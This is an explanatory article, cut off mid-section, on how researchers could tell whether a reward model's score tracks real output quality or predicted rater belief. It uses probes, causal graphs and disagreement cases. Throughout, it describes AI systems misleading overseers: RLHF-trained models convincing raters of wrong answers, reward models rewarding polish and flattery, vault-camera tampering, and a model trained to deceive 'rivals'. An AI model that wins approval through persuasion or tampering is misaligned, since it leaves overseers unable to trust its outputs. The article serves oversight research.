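# Internal evidence about what a reward model tracks: output quality or predicted rater belief

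## What a reward model learns and what its score could track

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt together with an AI system's output and returns one number, a score for how good the output is. Developers build reward models because they have no automatic test for much of what they want from a language model, such as clear explanations and sensible advice. Instead, they ask people to compare pairs of outputs. The reward model learns to predict which output these raters prefer, and developers then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have all used it.

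The labels in this procedure record what raters preferred, and raters make mistakes, such as preferring a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A high score may therefore mean that an output is good, or only that a rater would think it is. An output's quality and a rater's opinion of it match for most everyday outputs, but they differ when outputs are too long or difficult for raters to judge. In those cases, researchers can't tell from the score alone which one it tracks, but they can look for evidence in the numbers the network computes on the way to the score. To know what to look for, they need to understand how comparisons become scores and define the two possibilities precisely.

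### From comparisons to a score

A training example consists of a prompt, two outputs and a record of which output the rater chose. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it as follows. Each output has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and a judge picks output A over output B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into a statement about the difference between two scores:

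P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance of winning, and a lead of 4 points gives 98%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

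The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. When it trails, gradient descent pushes the two scores towards the rater's order by changing the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

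The network that produces the score nearly always starts out as a language model already trained on a large body of text. It receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A single number in this list rarely has a meaning that a person could name. One of the models Nadaf (2026) worked with in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, is the open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Each layer adds its own contribution to the list it receives, so the activation that leaves the last layer is the sum of all the layers' contributions at that token. The network processes text from left to right, so only the final token's activation can draw on the whole prompt and the whole output.

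A language model would turn this last activation into probabilities for the next word. A reward model has a reward head in that place, a linear map from the activation to one number:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the activation at the last token, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The constant b cancels out of the loss because both outputs in a pair receive it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the standard recipe discards the network's outputs at earlier tokens. The recipe is the same for small and large models. *CRISP* (2026) is a pair of reward models for culturally appropriate answers, built by adding a head with random starting weights to language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and training head and network together. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) fits a linear head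 to a model of 72 billion parameters and describes the resulting score as a "proxy metric" for quality.

A reward model's score is a proxy for quality, because the loss has no term for quality itself. The textbook describes a related kind of network, the outcome reward model, which learns from labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect. One can also apply the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is not. This changes only the source of the labels, not the architecture or the formula. So a reward model's design doesn't show what its score tracks, which depends on the labels and on what the network computes to predict them.

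### Actual and believed features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the difference between a good output and a convincing one into two formulas. They assume that a rater cares about certain features of an output, such as correctness or simplicity. The true value of the output is a sum over these features:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

The letter ξ stands for the complete record of what the AI system did, which for a language model is the output itself. The letter ω stands for one feature, and the sum runs over all features that the rater cares about. λ(ξ, ω) is the extent to which the feature is actually present. R(ω) is how much the rater values it, a negative number if the feature is a defect. The rater's judgment has the same form with one replacement:

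G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

Here o is what the rater observes, and ε(o, ω) is the extent to which the rater believes feature ω is present. The values R(ω) are the same in both formulas, so on this account a rater who approves a bad output has good values but a false belief.

A rater can form false beliefs because they do not see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and redirects the error messages, so the user sees a clean log and concludes that the installation went well. A rater can also see every word of an output and still misjudge it, which is the harder case for reward models of text. Lang and Forré mention an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a person may read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

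Suppose a prompt asks for the proof of a theorem, and the output is a page of tidy mathematics in which one step does not follow. A rater with ten minutes would accept the proof, though an expert with an afternoon would find the gap. Suppose also that the rater values correctness at 3 and readability at 1 (illustrative numbers). The proof is readable but incorrect, so its true value is 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1. The rater believes it is both readable and correct, and so values it at 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4. A reward model that tracks output quality gives the proof a 1, while one that tracks predicted rater belief (its estimate of how good the rater will think the output is) gives it a 4.

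A reward model that gives the second score may still have detected the gap. It could compute that the step fails, compute separately that someone with ten minutes would not notice, and base the score only on the second result. It could also have missed the gap itself. These two cases look the same from outside the network. The model's usual input contains the prompt and the output but nothing about who judged them, so it can at best predict the belief of a typical rater in the dataset.

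Lang, Foote and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, standard training recovers the value raters judge outputs to have, up to a constant. This holds if raters choose according to how good things look to them and the same events always look the same. If raters observe everything and judge it accordingly, training recovers the true value, again up to a constant. With unlimited data, training on fallible raters' choices therefore produces a predictor of rater belief. But real datasets are finite, and output quality and rater belief lead to different choices only in disagreement cases, where an output is wrong but convinces the rater, or is right but does not. If a dataset contains few of these cases, a network that tracks quality fits the labels almost as well as one that tracks belief, and the theorem does not determine which of them training will produce.

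### Surface cues

A reward model might learn raters' habits without estimating whether an output is correct or what a reader would conclude about it. It could rely on surface cues, which are properties such as length, confidence or agreement with the user that sway raters without making an output correct. For proofs, a network might add one point each for an orderly opening, numbered steps, textbook notation and a firm closing line. The flawed proof has all four, so it gets a 4, the same score a predictor of rater belief would give it.

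Distinguishing these two requires a different proof, with the same polish but an error in the second line that any rater would catch. The table adds this proof and a correct one so terse that the rater gives up and rejects it.

| Proof | Score if the model tracks quality | Score if it tracks predicted rater belief | Score if it adds up surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, polished, easy to follow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
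| Polished, with a gap the rater misses | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Polished, with a blunder the rater catches | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound but terse; the rater rejects it | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Reward models rely considerably on such cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four open reward models on five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one cue while leaving the rest roughly unchanged, then compared which version the reward models and human judges preferred. On average, the presence of a cue correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice. The models went against the human majority in about 39% of all comparisons, and in more than half of those for jargon and for vagueness.

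This result helps distinguish predicting a rater from counting cues. A good predictor of rater belief would have followed the judges in slightly disfavoring jargon and padding, and these models did not. The evidence is limited, because the judges were paid participants recruited for the study, and the people who provided the training labels may have had different tastes. The sample was also only 100 pairs per cue. The models mostly agreed with the judges about list formatting, so the test does not separate the two explanations for that cue.

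The habit may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons on which the four models had trained. When only one answer used list formatting, that answer had won 65.5% of the time. With no other information about these pairs, a network could reduce its average loss from 0.69 to 0.64 by adding about 0.64 points for a list. That is a small gain, but detecting a list is much easier than checking a proof.

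Work on benchmarks points the same way. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, found mostly structural cues in the preference benchmark RewardBench2, such as length thresholds and counts of formatting marks. It describes the mathematics portion as one that "rewards a didactic opener over correctness". *SteerRM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which many reward models fell to nearly random accuracy once its designers controlled for style. This doesn't show that all reward models rely on style, and a single model could combine several methods. For example, it could check arithmetic properly, guess what the reader will believe when an argument is long, and give a bonus for headings throughout.

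### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a well-known report from the Alignment Research Center, discusses the distinction between what is true and what a person would conclude. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and an AI system that operates the vault's machinery. The system's core component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People look at the forecast footage and judge whether the diamond is safe. Another model learns to predict these judgments, and a search procedure selects the actions with the best predicted judgments.

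Some series of actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine and people approve. The predictor still forecast that footage correctly, so its internal computation almost certainly contains some information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how to get at this information. Their baseline proposal adds a second head, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers.

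Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast footage. Their answers agree on every training question, so they have the same loss. Once the stronger system finds a trick that people cannot detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

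Like the reporter, a reward model learns from human labels and is a head on a network that learned most of what it contains from other training. A reward model that tracks output quality corresponds to the direct translator, and one that tracks predicted rater belief corresponds to the human simulator. But the comparison fails in several ways that matter for anyone who wants to examine the model's internals.

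The reporter answers a question of fact, whereas a score blends correctness with readability and everything else that raters like, so it can rise for reasons unrelated to either reporter. The baseline reporter's training data also contain only questions that people can answer with confidence, while reward-model datasets include comparisons that raters got wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that any such error favours the human simulator.

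More important, the vault's predictor must register the tampering to do its job, but nothing similar forces a reward model to register a gap in a proof. If the network cannot detect the gap, its best estimate of the proof's quality is also 4, and a model that tracks quality gives the same score as one that tracks rater belief. A high score for a bad proof is therefore evidence of belief-tracking only if the network could have detected the flaw. In the vault story, the model that learns to predict people's judgments of the footage resembles a reward model more closely than the reporter does. Its designers want it to predict rater belief, and they add a reporter because even an accurate prediction of that belief would reward tampering with the camera.

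### What the scores leave open

Scores can help show what a reward model tracks when someone knows which proofs are sound. A researcher with an answer key can assemble proofs like those in the table, score them with a reward model and see which column the scores resemble. Now suppose a proof at the edge of research, which nobody can check, scores well above a rival proof. A model that tracks quality would produce that result if the proof were better, one that tracks rater belief if it were more convincing, and one that adds up cues if it were more polished. Without a label for the proof, no score could rule out any of these explanations. Asking more raters does not help, because their verdicts are what a model that tracks rater belief predicts. Outputs that people cannot reliably check are already a practical concern. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which people short of time or expertise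 overrated a model's answers and programs.

Lang and Forré also give an example in which even complete knowledge of the rater's beliefs would not be enough to determine what the rater values. A rater evaluates four blocks of code, one of which contains a security hole that the rater overlooks. Because the rater believes that none of the blocks has a hole, the value they attach to security holes doesn't affect their feedback. Even a score that adds points for security holes fits all the feedback perfectly. Adding a block whose hole the rater notices removes the ambiguity, but only for someone who knows what the rater believed about each block, which ordinary preference data do not record.

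This general problem is called reward identifiability. Lamparth and colleagues summarise earlier findings that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about limited data. Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. They prove that a score on a fixed set of test outputs cannot show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another cue, even if the tester knows the true reward of every output in the set. Tests on problems with known answers are still worth running, but they cannot show on their own how the model computes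 its scores elsewhere.

### Directions and probes

Evidence from inside a network begins with its activations, and the simplest way to describe what they contain is in terms of directions. An activation made up of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, so that points further along it might belong to more confident texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a basic method for finding one, which is to subtract the average activation for texts that lack the property from the average for texts that have it. The dot product of a new activation with the result measures how far along the line that activation lies. Researchers have found such directions for honesty and emotion, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*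 (2026) cites a finding that a single direction can control whether a language model refuses a request.

The weights w of the reward head are a direction too, and Nadaf treats them as the natural axis for studying a reward model. The score depends on the last activation only through its position along w. Two activations that differ at right angles to w receive exactly the same score. This leaves 4,095 independent directions in which a reward model of that size could carry information, for instance that a step in the proof fails, without any effect on the number that comes out. (In earlier layers the separation is less clean, since later layers can move information from one direction to another.)

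A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To look for correctness, the researcher runs the reward model on many proofs whose soundness is known, stores an activation h for each, and fits a list of weights v and a constant c so that σ(v·h + c) is close to 1 for sound proofs and 0 for flawed ones. The researcher then tests the probe on proofs not used in training. The reward model does not change. This linear probe has the same form as the reward head, but its weights come from the researcher's labels and do not affect the score. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the weights of a linear probe point roughly from the average activation of one class to that of the other.

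Probes take little compute, but their results are easy to overinterpret. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a linear probe tests only whether a linear map can recover the information. If a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that no linear map can extract. A successful probe may have learned the task from its training labels with little help from the network. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary labels and check that it does much worse. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that even when a probe's success is sound, the property may be one of the main axes along which the activations vary or only one weak signal among thousands. In a reward model, either kind of signal could lie in a direction that the head ignores, so a probe that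 detects the gap in a proof does not show that the gap lowers the proof's score.

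## What would separate quality from rater belief

To tell whether a score tracks output quality or predicted rater belief, a researcher needs answers that would score differently depending on which one it tracks. These are answers that are right but don't convince the rater, or wrong but do. The table sorts 1,000 invented answers by whether they are right and whether they convince the rater.

| Answer | Number | Rater's label | Score that follows quality | Score that follows belief |
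|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 600 | approve | high | high |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 300 | reject | low | low |
| Wrong but convincing | 80 | approve | low | high |
| Right but unconvincing | 20 | reject | high | low |

A score that follows belief matches the rater's label on all 1,000 answers, while a score that follows quality matches 900 and misses the 100 where quality and belief disagree. Without those 100 answers, both scores match all 900 remaining labels, and adding thousands more answers on which quality and belief agree would not separate them.

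Even with an answer key, a researcher who averages over all the answers can miss the difference between tracking quality and tracking rater belief. Suppose the researcher uses AUROC to measure how well the belief-following score ranks right answers above wrong ones, counting ties as half. The AUROC on all thousand answers is 0.88, which suggests a decent but imperfect detector of correctness. On the 100 disagreement cases, it is 0 because the score ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

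A score might also mix the two. Let C be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let B be 1 if the answer convinces the rater and 0 if it does not, and suppose that

score = a·C + b·B

Right and convincing answers then score a + b, and wrong and unconvincing ones score 0, so the 900 agreeing answers determine only the sum of a and b. If the sum is 3, the score could be all quality (a = 3, b = 0), all belief (a = 0, b = 3) or an equal mix. A wrong but convincing answer scores b and a right but unconvincing one scores a, so these two cells give the weights separately. The agreeing answers still help rule out surface cues, as the polished proof with an obvious blunder did.

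Output quality and rater belief sometimes diverge in practice. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often raters make such mistakes with text. Their raters had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a long passage, together with the model's argument for it. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human evaluations of such arguments. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, raters approved 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Its accuracy hardly improved. So a reward model whose training data contained few convincing errors may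 have to score many once a language model trains against it.

### Two causal graphs

Scores on disagreement cases can't settle which one the network tracks, because a network that tracks quality may still score a flawed proof highly if it failed to detect the error. Researchers also have to examine how the network computes the score, and a causal graph can show the possibilities compactly. An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second when the others are held fixed. "Correctness" in the graph means the network's own estimate of whether the answer is right, which may be mistaken.

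Quality: correctness → score

Belief: correctness → predicted rater belief → score

The belief graph also has an arrow from persuasiveness to predicted rater belief, because fluent wording or a well-hidden error makes approval more likely. Both graphs omit readability and other things raters value. A network could also have both routes, like the blend of a and b above.

The belief graph includes correctness because raters catch many errors. In the invented data, a network that always predicted approval would match 680 of the rater's labels, while one that predicted approval for all the correct answers and no others would match 900. Training a network to predict this rater therefore rewards it for estimating correctness. It can match the remaining 100 labels only by also estimating which errors the rater will overlook and which correct answers the rater will reject.

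A programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a real example. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (small checks of its output), of which there were 34 on average. Because raters in a pilot study mostly tried a few simple inputs, the researchers used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for rater approval during training. The stand-in's correlation with real raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters, while true correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with those verdicts. The stand-in is a belief-following score, but computing it requires running the program and checking part of its behavior, so anyone who looked inside it for signs of correctness would find them.

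Finding an estimate of correctness in a reward model's activations is therefore consistent with both graphs. So is the stronger finding that the network uses this estimate, because erasing it could change the score either directly or through predicted rater belief. The graphs differ only in the direct effect of correctness on the score. If correctness changes while predicted rater belief stays fixed, the score should change under the quality graph but not under the belief graph. To measure this, a researcher must first locate both quantities and then intervene on the activations.

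Separating quality from rater belief also requires a network whose estimate of correctness differs from its prediction of the rater's belief. If a network misses every gap that raters miss, its C and B are equal even in the disagreement cells, and no experiment on those answers can separate a from b.

### When two labels coincide

Quality and predicted rater belief are difficult to locate with a probe because the probe inherits any ambiguity in its training labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a game simple enough to label completely. A system prompt tells a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and gives a rival the opposite value. The user also supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, and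 the model answers with one letter. The letters change from trial to trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is what the rules of the game require the model to give. With an ally the two are identical, and with a rival they are opposites. Suppose one researcher fits a probe for the true bit on ally trials, and another fits a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. They have the same activations and the same list of zeros and ones, so they get the same probe. It may be perfectly accurate on new ally trials, but that accuracy cannot show which property it measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two readings make opposite predictions, and for this one probe

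AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

The equation follows from the labels alone and holds for any network.

For the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then collected 1,000 trials from each of three training runs and fitted one set of probes for the true bit to about 350 ally trials and another to 700 trials of both kinds. On held-out rival trials, the final-layer probes fitted to ally trials alone had an average AUROC of 0.006, while those fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 in all three runs. A linear map could therefore still recover the truth from the same activations, although the 0.006 alone might have suggested that training had taught the model to hide or discard it.

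A probe can still track the right property when the labels for both properties coincide. Two other models in the study had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. Nobody could have told from the ally trials which property any of these probes would track.

Another experiment compared 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals, using the same Llama-3.1-8B weights throughout. When Jayabahu refitted the probe on ally trials for each wording, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe from a reference wording, applied to all 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. A researcher who compares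 reward models, or checkpoints of one model, by fitting a new probe to each could mistake such variation for a difference in what the networks contain. But freezing the probe is not always safer. A frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on a version in which the model had to work out the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The argument also applies to reward models if agreement cases, where the rater and an answer key agree, replace ally trials and disagreement cases replace rival trials. If a researcher fits a correctness probe only on agreement cases, its AUROCs for correctness and rater belief on disagreement cases must add up to 1, so 0.1 for correctness would mean 0.9 for rater belief. The same risk applies to probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, since raters mostly judge easy questions correctly. Jayabahu's remedy was to add labelled rival trials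 to the training set. For a reward model, that means adding disagreement cases labelled by someone who can check what the rater could not.

The design with both kinds of trial had about twice as much data, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts, so the results do not show how much of the gain from 0.006 to 1.000 comes from separating the labels. A more important limit for this use is that the prompt contains the bit, so the successful probe may have recovered a retained copy of the prompt. A reward model has to work out whether a proof is sound.

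Jayabahu addressed part of this with prompts that give two queue lengths and a rule for deriving the bit from them. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that the probe read a result the model had computed. But no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so with reinforcement learning failed. Recovering the bit also did not show that the model used it. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the direction found by the more successful probe, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested.

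In Jayabahu's game, the labels coincide exactly on ally trials. In ordinary data they coincide only most of the time, but *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the exceptions would lead a probe to the right property. The study crosses correctness with a language model's judgement of its own answer, and is the closest published study to the four-cell design for reward models.

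Lu sampled eight answers per question from each of four language models, on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept the pairs where the model was confident in both verdicts. Lu recorded activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model about its belief. If a direction in these activations tracks correctness, right answers that the model rejects should lie further along it than wrong answers that the model endorses. The order should be reversed if the direction tracks the model's judgement of its own answers.

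Lu subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones in one subject, and tested the resulting direction on the conflicting answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction followed self-judgement. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose correctness shifts activations by a vector u in one direction or the other, and self-judgement shifts them by a vector v. The difference between answers that are right and endorsed and answers that are wrong and rejected then points along u + v. On the conflicting answers, the gap between wrong endorsed ones and right rejected ones along that direction is proportional to

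|v|² − |u|²

so whichever property moves the activations more decides the order.

Lu also tried to isolate correctness by comparing right and wrong answers with the same verdict and averaging the two differences:

correctness direction = ½[(right, endorsed − wrong, endorsed) + (right, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

Each term is an average activation. In every model, even this direction ranked the conflicting answers in the wrong order when applied to the other subject. But the matching direction for self-judgement transferred above chance every time. Balancing the cells during fitting is therefore not enough, and a researcher also needs to test on disagreement cases from a new domain.

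A rater's verdict could replace self-judgement in these formulas without any other change, but it is unknown whether the result would be the same. A language model's judgement of its own answer may be represented more strongly in its activations than an outside rater's judgement is in a reward model's. Lu also selected questions that each model answered inconsistently but judged confidently, so the results do not show how probes behave on typical answers.

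### When a network represents something

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this ambiguity, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain state in an animal's brain is usually caused by dogs but sometimes by a fox at dusk. The state might mean "dog" and be wrong about the fox, or it might mean "dog or fox at dusk" and be right in both cases. Knowing what causes the state isn't enough to tell which it means. The same problem arises if a state in a reward model responds to both sound proofs and convincing flawed ones. It could represent soundness and sometimes be wrong, or represent "would convince the rater" and be right each time.

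According to one family of theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Training gives a reward model the function of predicting raters' choices, which seems to favor rater belief, but states inside the network may have other functions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, as humans do although evolution selected them for reproduction. A reward model might likewise contain a state whose function is to indicate correctness, because that helps to predict raters' choices. If the training data contain no cases where correctness and rater belief differ, training selects equally for either function.

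Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophical ideas into experiments. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property, which a researcher shows by training a probe that predicts it on new inputs.
- Use: the system uses that information for its task. Reducing the information, while leaving other properties alone, should make the output worse in a way that fits the property.
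- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. Where they are wrong, correcting them should improve the output.

The information criterion is easy to meet and does little to distinguish quality from rater belief. In the invented table, uncertainty about the rater's verdict is 0.90 bits, and knowing whether the answer is right reduces it by 0.49 bits. Any state that encodes correctness there therefore also carries information about rater belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies probing's reliance on what information a state carries, rather than how the system uses it, as a general problem that interventions can sometimes remedy.

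Use is more demanding because the intervention must leave other properties alone. To show that a reward model uses correctness as such, a researcher must reduce the information about correctness without changing the predictions of probes for rater belief. This is impossible if correctness and rater belief agree on every answer, because the two probes are then the same. Harding says that when two properties are so correlated that nobody can vary one without the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. One solution Harding mentions is to intervene on a subset of inputs where the properties differ, which for a reward model are the disagreement cases.

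The result of applying the misrepresentation criterion depends partly on what the researcher takes the reward model to be for. Take the polished proof with a gap, and suppose some state in the network marks it as sound. The researcher changes the state to "unsound" and the score falls from 4 to 1. Harding judges an output relative to a task and a measure of success. If the task is to match an answer key, the lower score is an improvement, so the state misrepresented soundness. If the task is to predict the rater, the lower score is worse, and the criterion finds no misrepresentation of soundness. The state was correct if it is read as a prediction that the rater will approve.

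Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, ties representation less closely to successful behavior. On this account, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property that the system can exploit, and if it plays a causal role in behavior that stays reliable when conditions vary slightly. Yetman gives the example of a person who reliably gets lost because they are holding a map of Toronto the wrong way round, though it is still a map. Similarly, a reward model could accurately represent a flaw in a proof and still give the proof a high score because the rater will miss the flaw. That high score would not count against the claim that the model represents correctness.

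Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation of truth in a language model, which a network can meet to varying degrees. One of them, accuracy, requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the researcher knows the truth and expects the model to know it too. They concede that many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. For example, their earlier work found that probes other researchers had trained on statements without negations were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the data included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". For a reward model, the property that could be mistaken for "right" is "right, and the rater would agree", and telling them apart requires cases where the right answer differs from what the rater believes.

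If a direction in a reward model is coherent, a statement and its negation should not both come out true, and a paraphrase should get the same reading as the original. Such a direction could still represent rater belief, because a consistent rater's beliefs are coherent too. But raters who each see only one answer can approve two persuasive answers that contradict each other. An accurate prediction of those raters' beliefs should be high for both answers, while an estimate of correctness should not. Checking the direction's readings on such pairs needs no answer key, but high readings on both answers would be weak evidence of rater belief, since a poor estimate of correctness could also produce them.

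Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. Raters judge some subjects better than others, so a direction for rater belief should match correctness closely in cooking, for example, but poorly in advanced mathematics. A direction for correctness should match it closely in both, provided the network can tell right answers from wrong ones in both. A probe that fails in some subjects is harder to interpret, because the network might track correctness separately in each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that even positive and negative statements about cities have different truth directions in language models.

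Their standard of use resembles Harding's. They consider it hard to test in language models, because nobody knows in general how a true belief should change a text. Reward models are easier in this respect because their output is one number, and lowering the network's estimate of correctness should lower that number. But the number should also fall under the belief graph, unless predicted rater belief stays fixed.

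### Weighing a finding

These standards can all yield evidence, but in very different amounts. A likelihood ratio measures the amount by dividing the probability of a finding under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. The ratio then multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(finding if the score tracks quality) / P(finding if it tracks belief)

The table applies this to three possible findings, starting from even odds. All the probabilities are invented.

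| Finding | Probability if quality | Probability if belief | Ratio | New probability of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads correctness from activations on ordinary answers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Erasing the correctness estimate changes the score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Changing correctness with predicted rater belief held fixed changes the score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |

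A successful probe barely changes the odds that the reward model tracks output quality, because a network that predicts rater belief would probably represent correctness too. Even ten such successes would raise the probability that it tracks quality to only 63%. That figure assumes the probes are independent, but ten probes on the same network with similar data are far from independent.

With these numbers, a failed probe would be stronger evidence than a successful one. The probability of failure is 0.05 if the score tracks quality and 0.10 if it tracks belief, so a failure halves the odds that the score tracks quality and leaves the probability at 33%. In practice the effect would be smaller, since a linear probe can also fail when the network contains the information.

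The third finding has a ratio of 8 only if the researcher held predicted rater belief fixed. If the intervention also disturbed that prediction, so that the score would change half the time even in a model that tracks belief, the ratio drops to 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, and the probability that the model tracks quality drops to 62%. The researcher can check for this with probes for rater belief, but only if disagreement cases have shown that the probes measure rater belief and not correctness.

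## Probing for correctness when the rater is fooled

Testing a correctness probe on answers that fool the rater helps show whether a reward model's score tracks quality or rater belief, because correctness and rater belief differ on those answers. Success on ordinary answers barely helps. Since 2023, researchers have run tests of this kind on language models and found that a network trained to give wrong answers often still contains information about the right ones. They have run very few such tests on reward models.

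### Setting up the study

To probe a reward model, a researcher needs answers whose correctness has been established without raters, such as programs with a full set of unit tests or answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. The researcher also needs a rater to judge each answer under ordinary labelling conditions, for example with a limit of a few minutes. The two labels sort the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether it convinced the rater.

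The researcher then runs the reward model on every prompt and answer and stores the activations at each layer. The last token is the obvious one to probe, because the reward head computes the score from it and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores until near the end of the text. Earlier tokens may still carry information about correctness. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved on existing error detectors for language models by probing the tokens that state the answer.

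Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the probe. It looks for weights v and a constant c that make the checked labels as probable as possible, by minimising

−Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ|v|², where p = σ(v·h + c)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the training answers. The last term penalises large weights. Some constraint like this is necessary because a probe with 4,096 weights can separate a few hundred answers perfectly, whatever their labels.

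A difference-in-means probe needs only two averages, μ₁ for the activations of right answers and μ₀ for those of wrong ones. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, write it as

v = μ₁ − μ₀

reading = (h − ½(μ₁ + μ₀))·v / |v|

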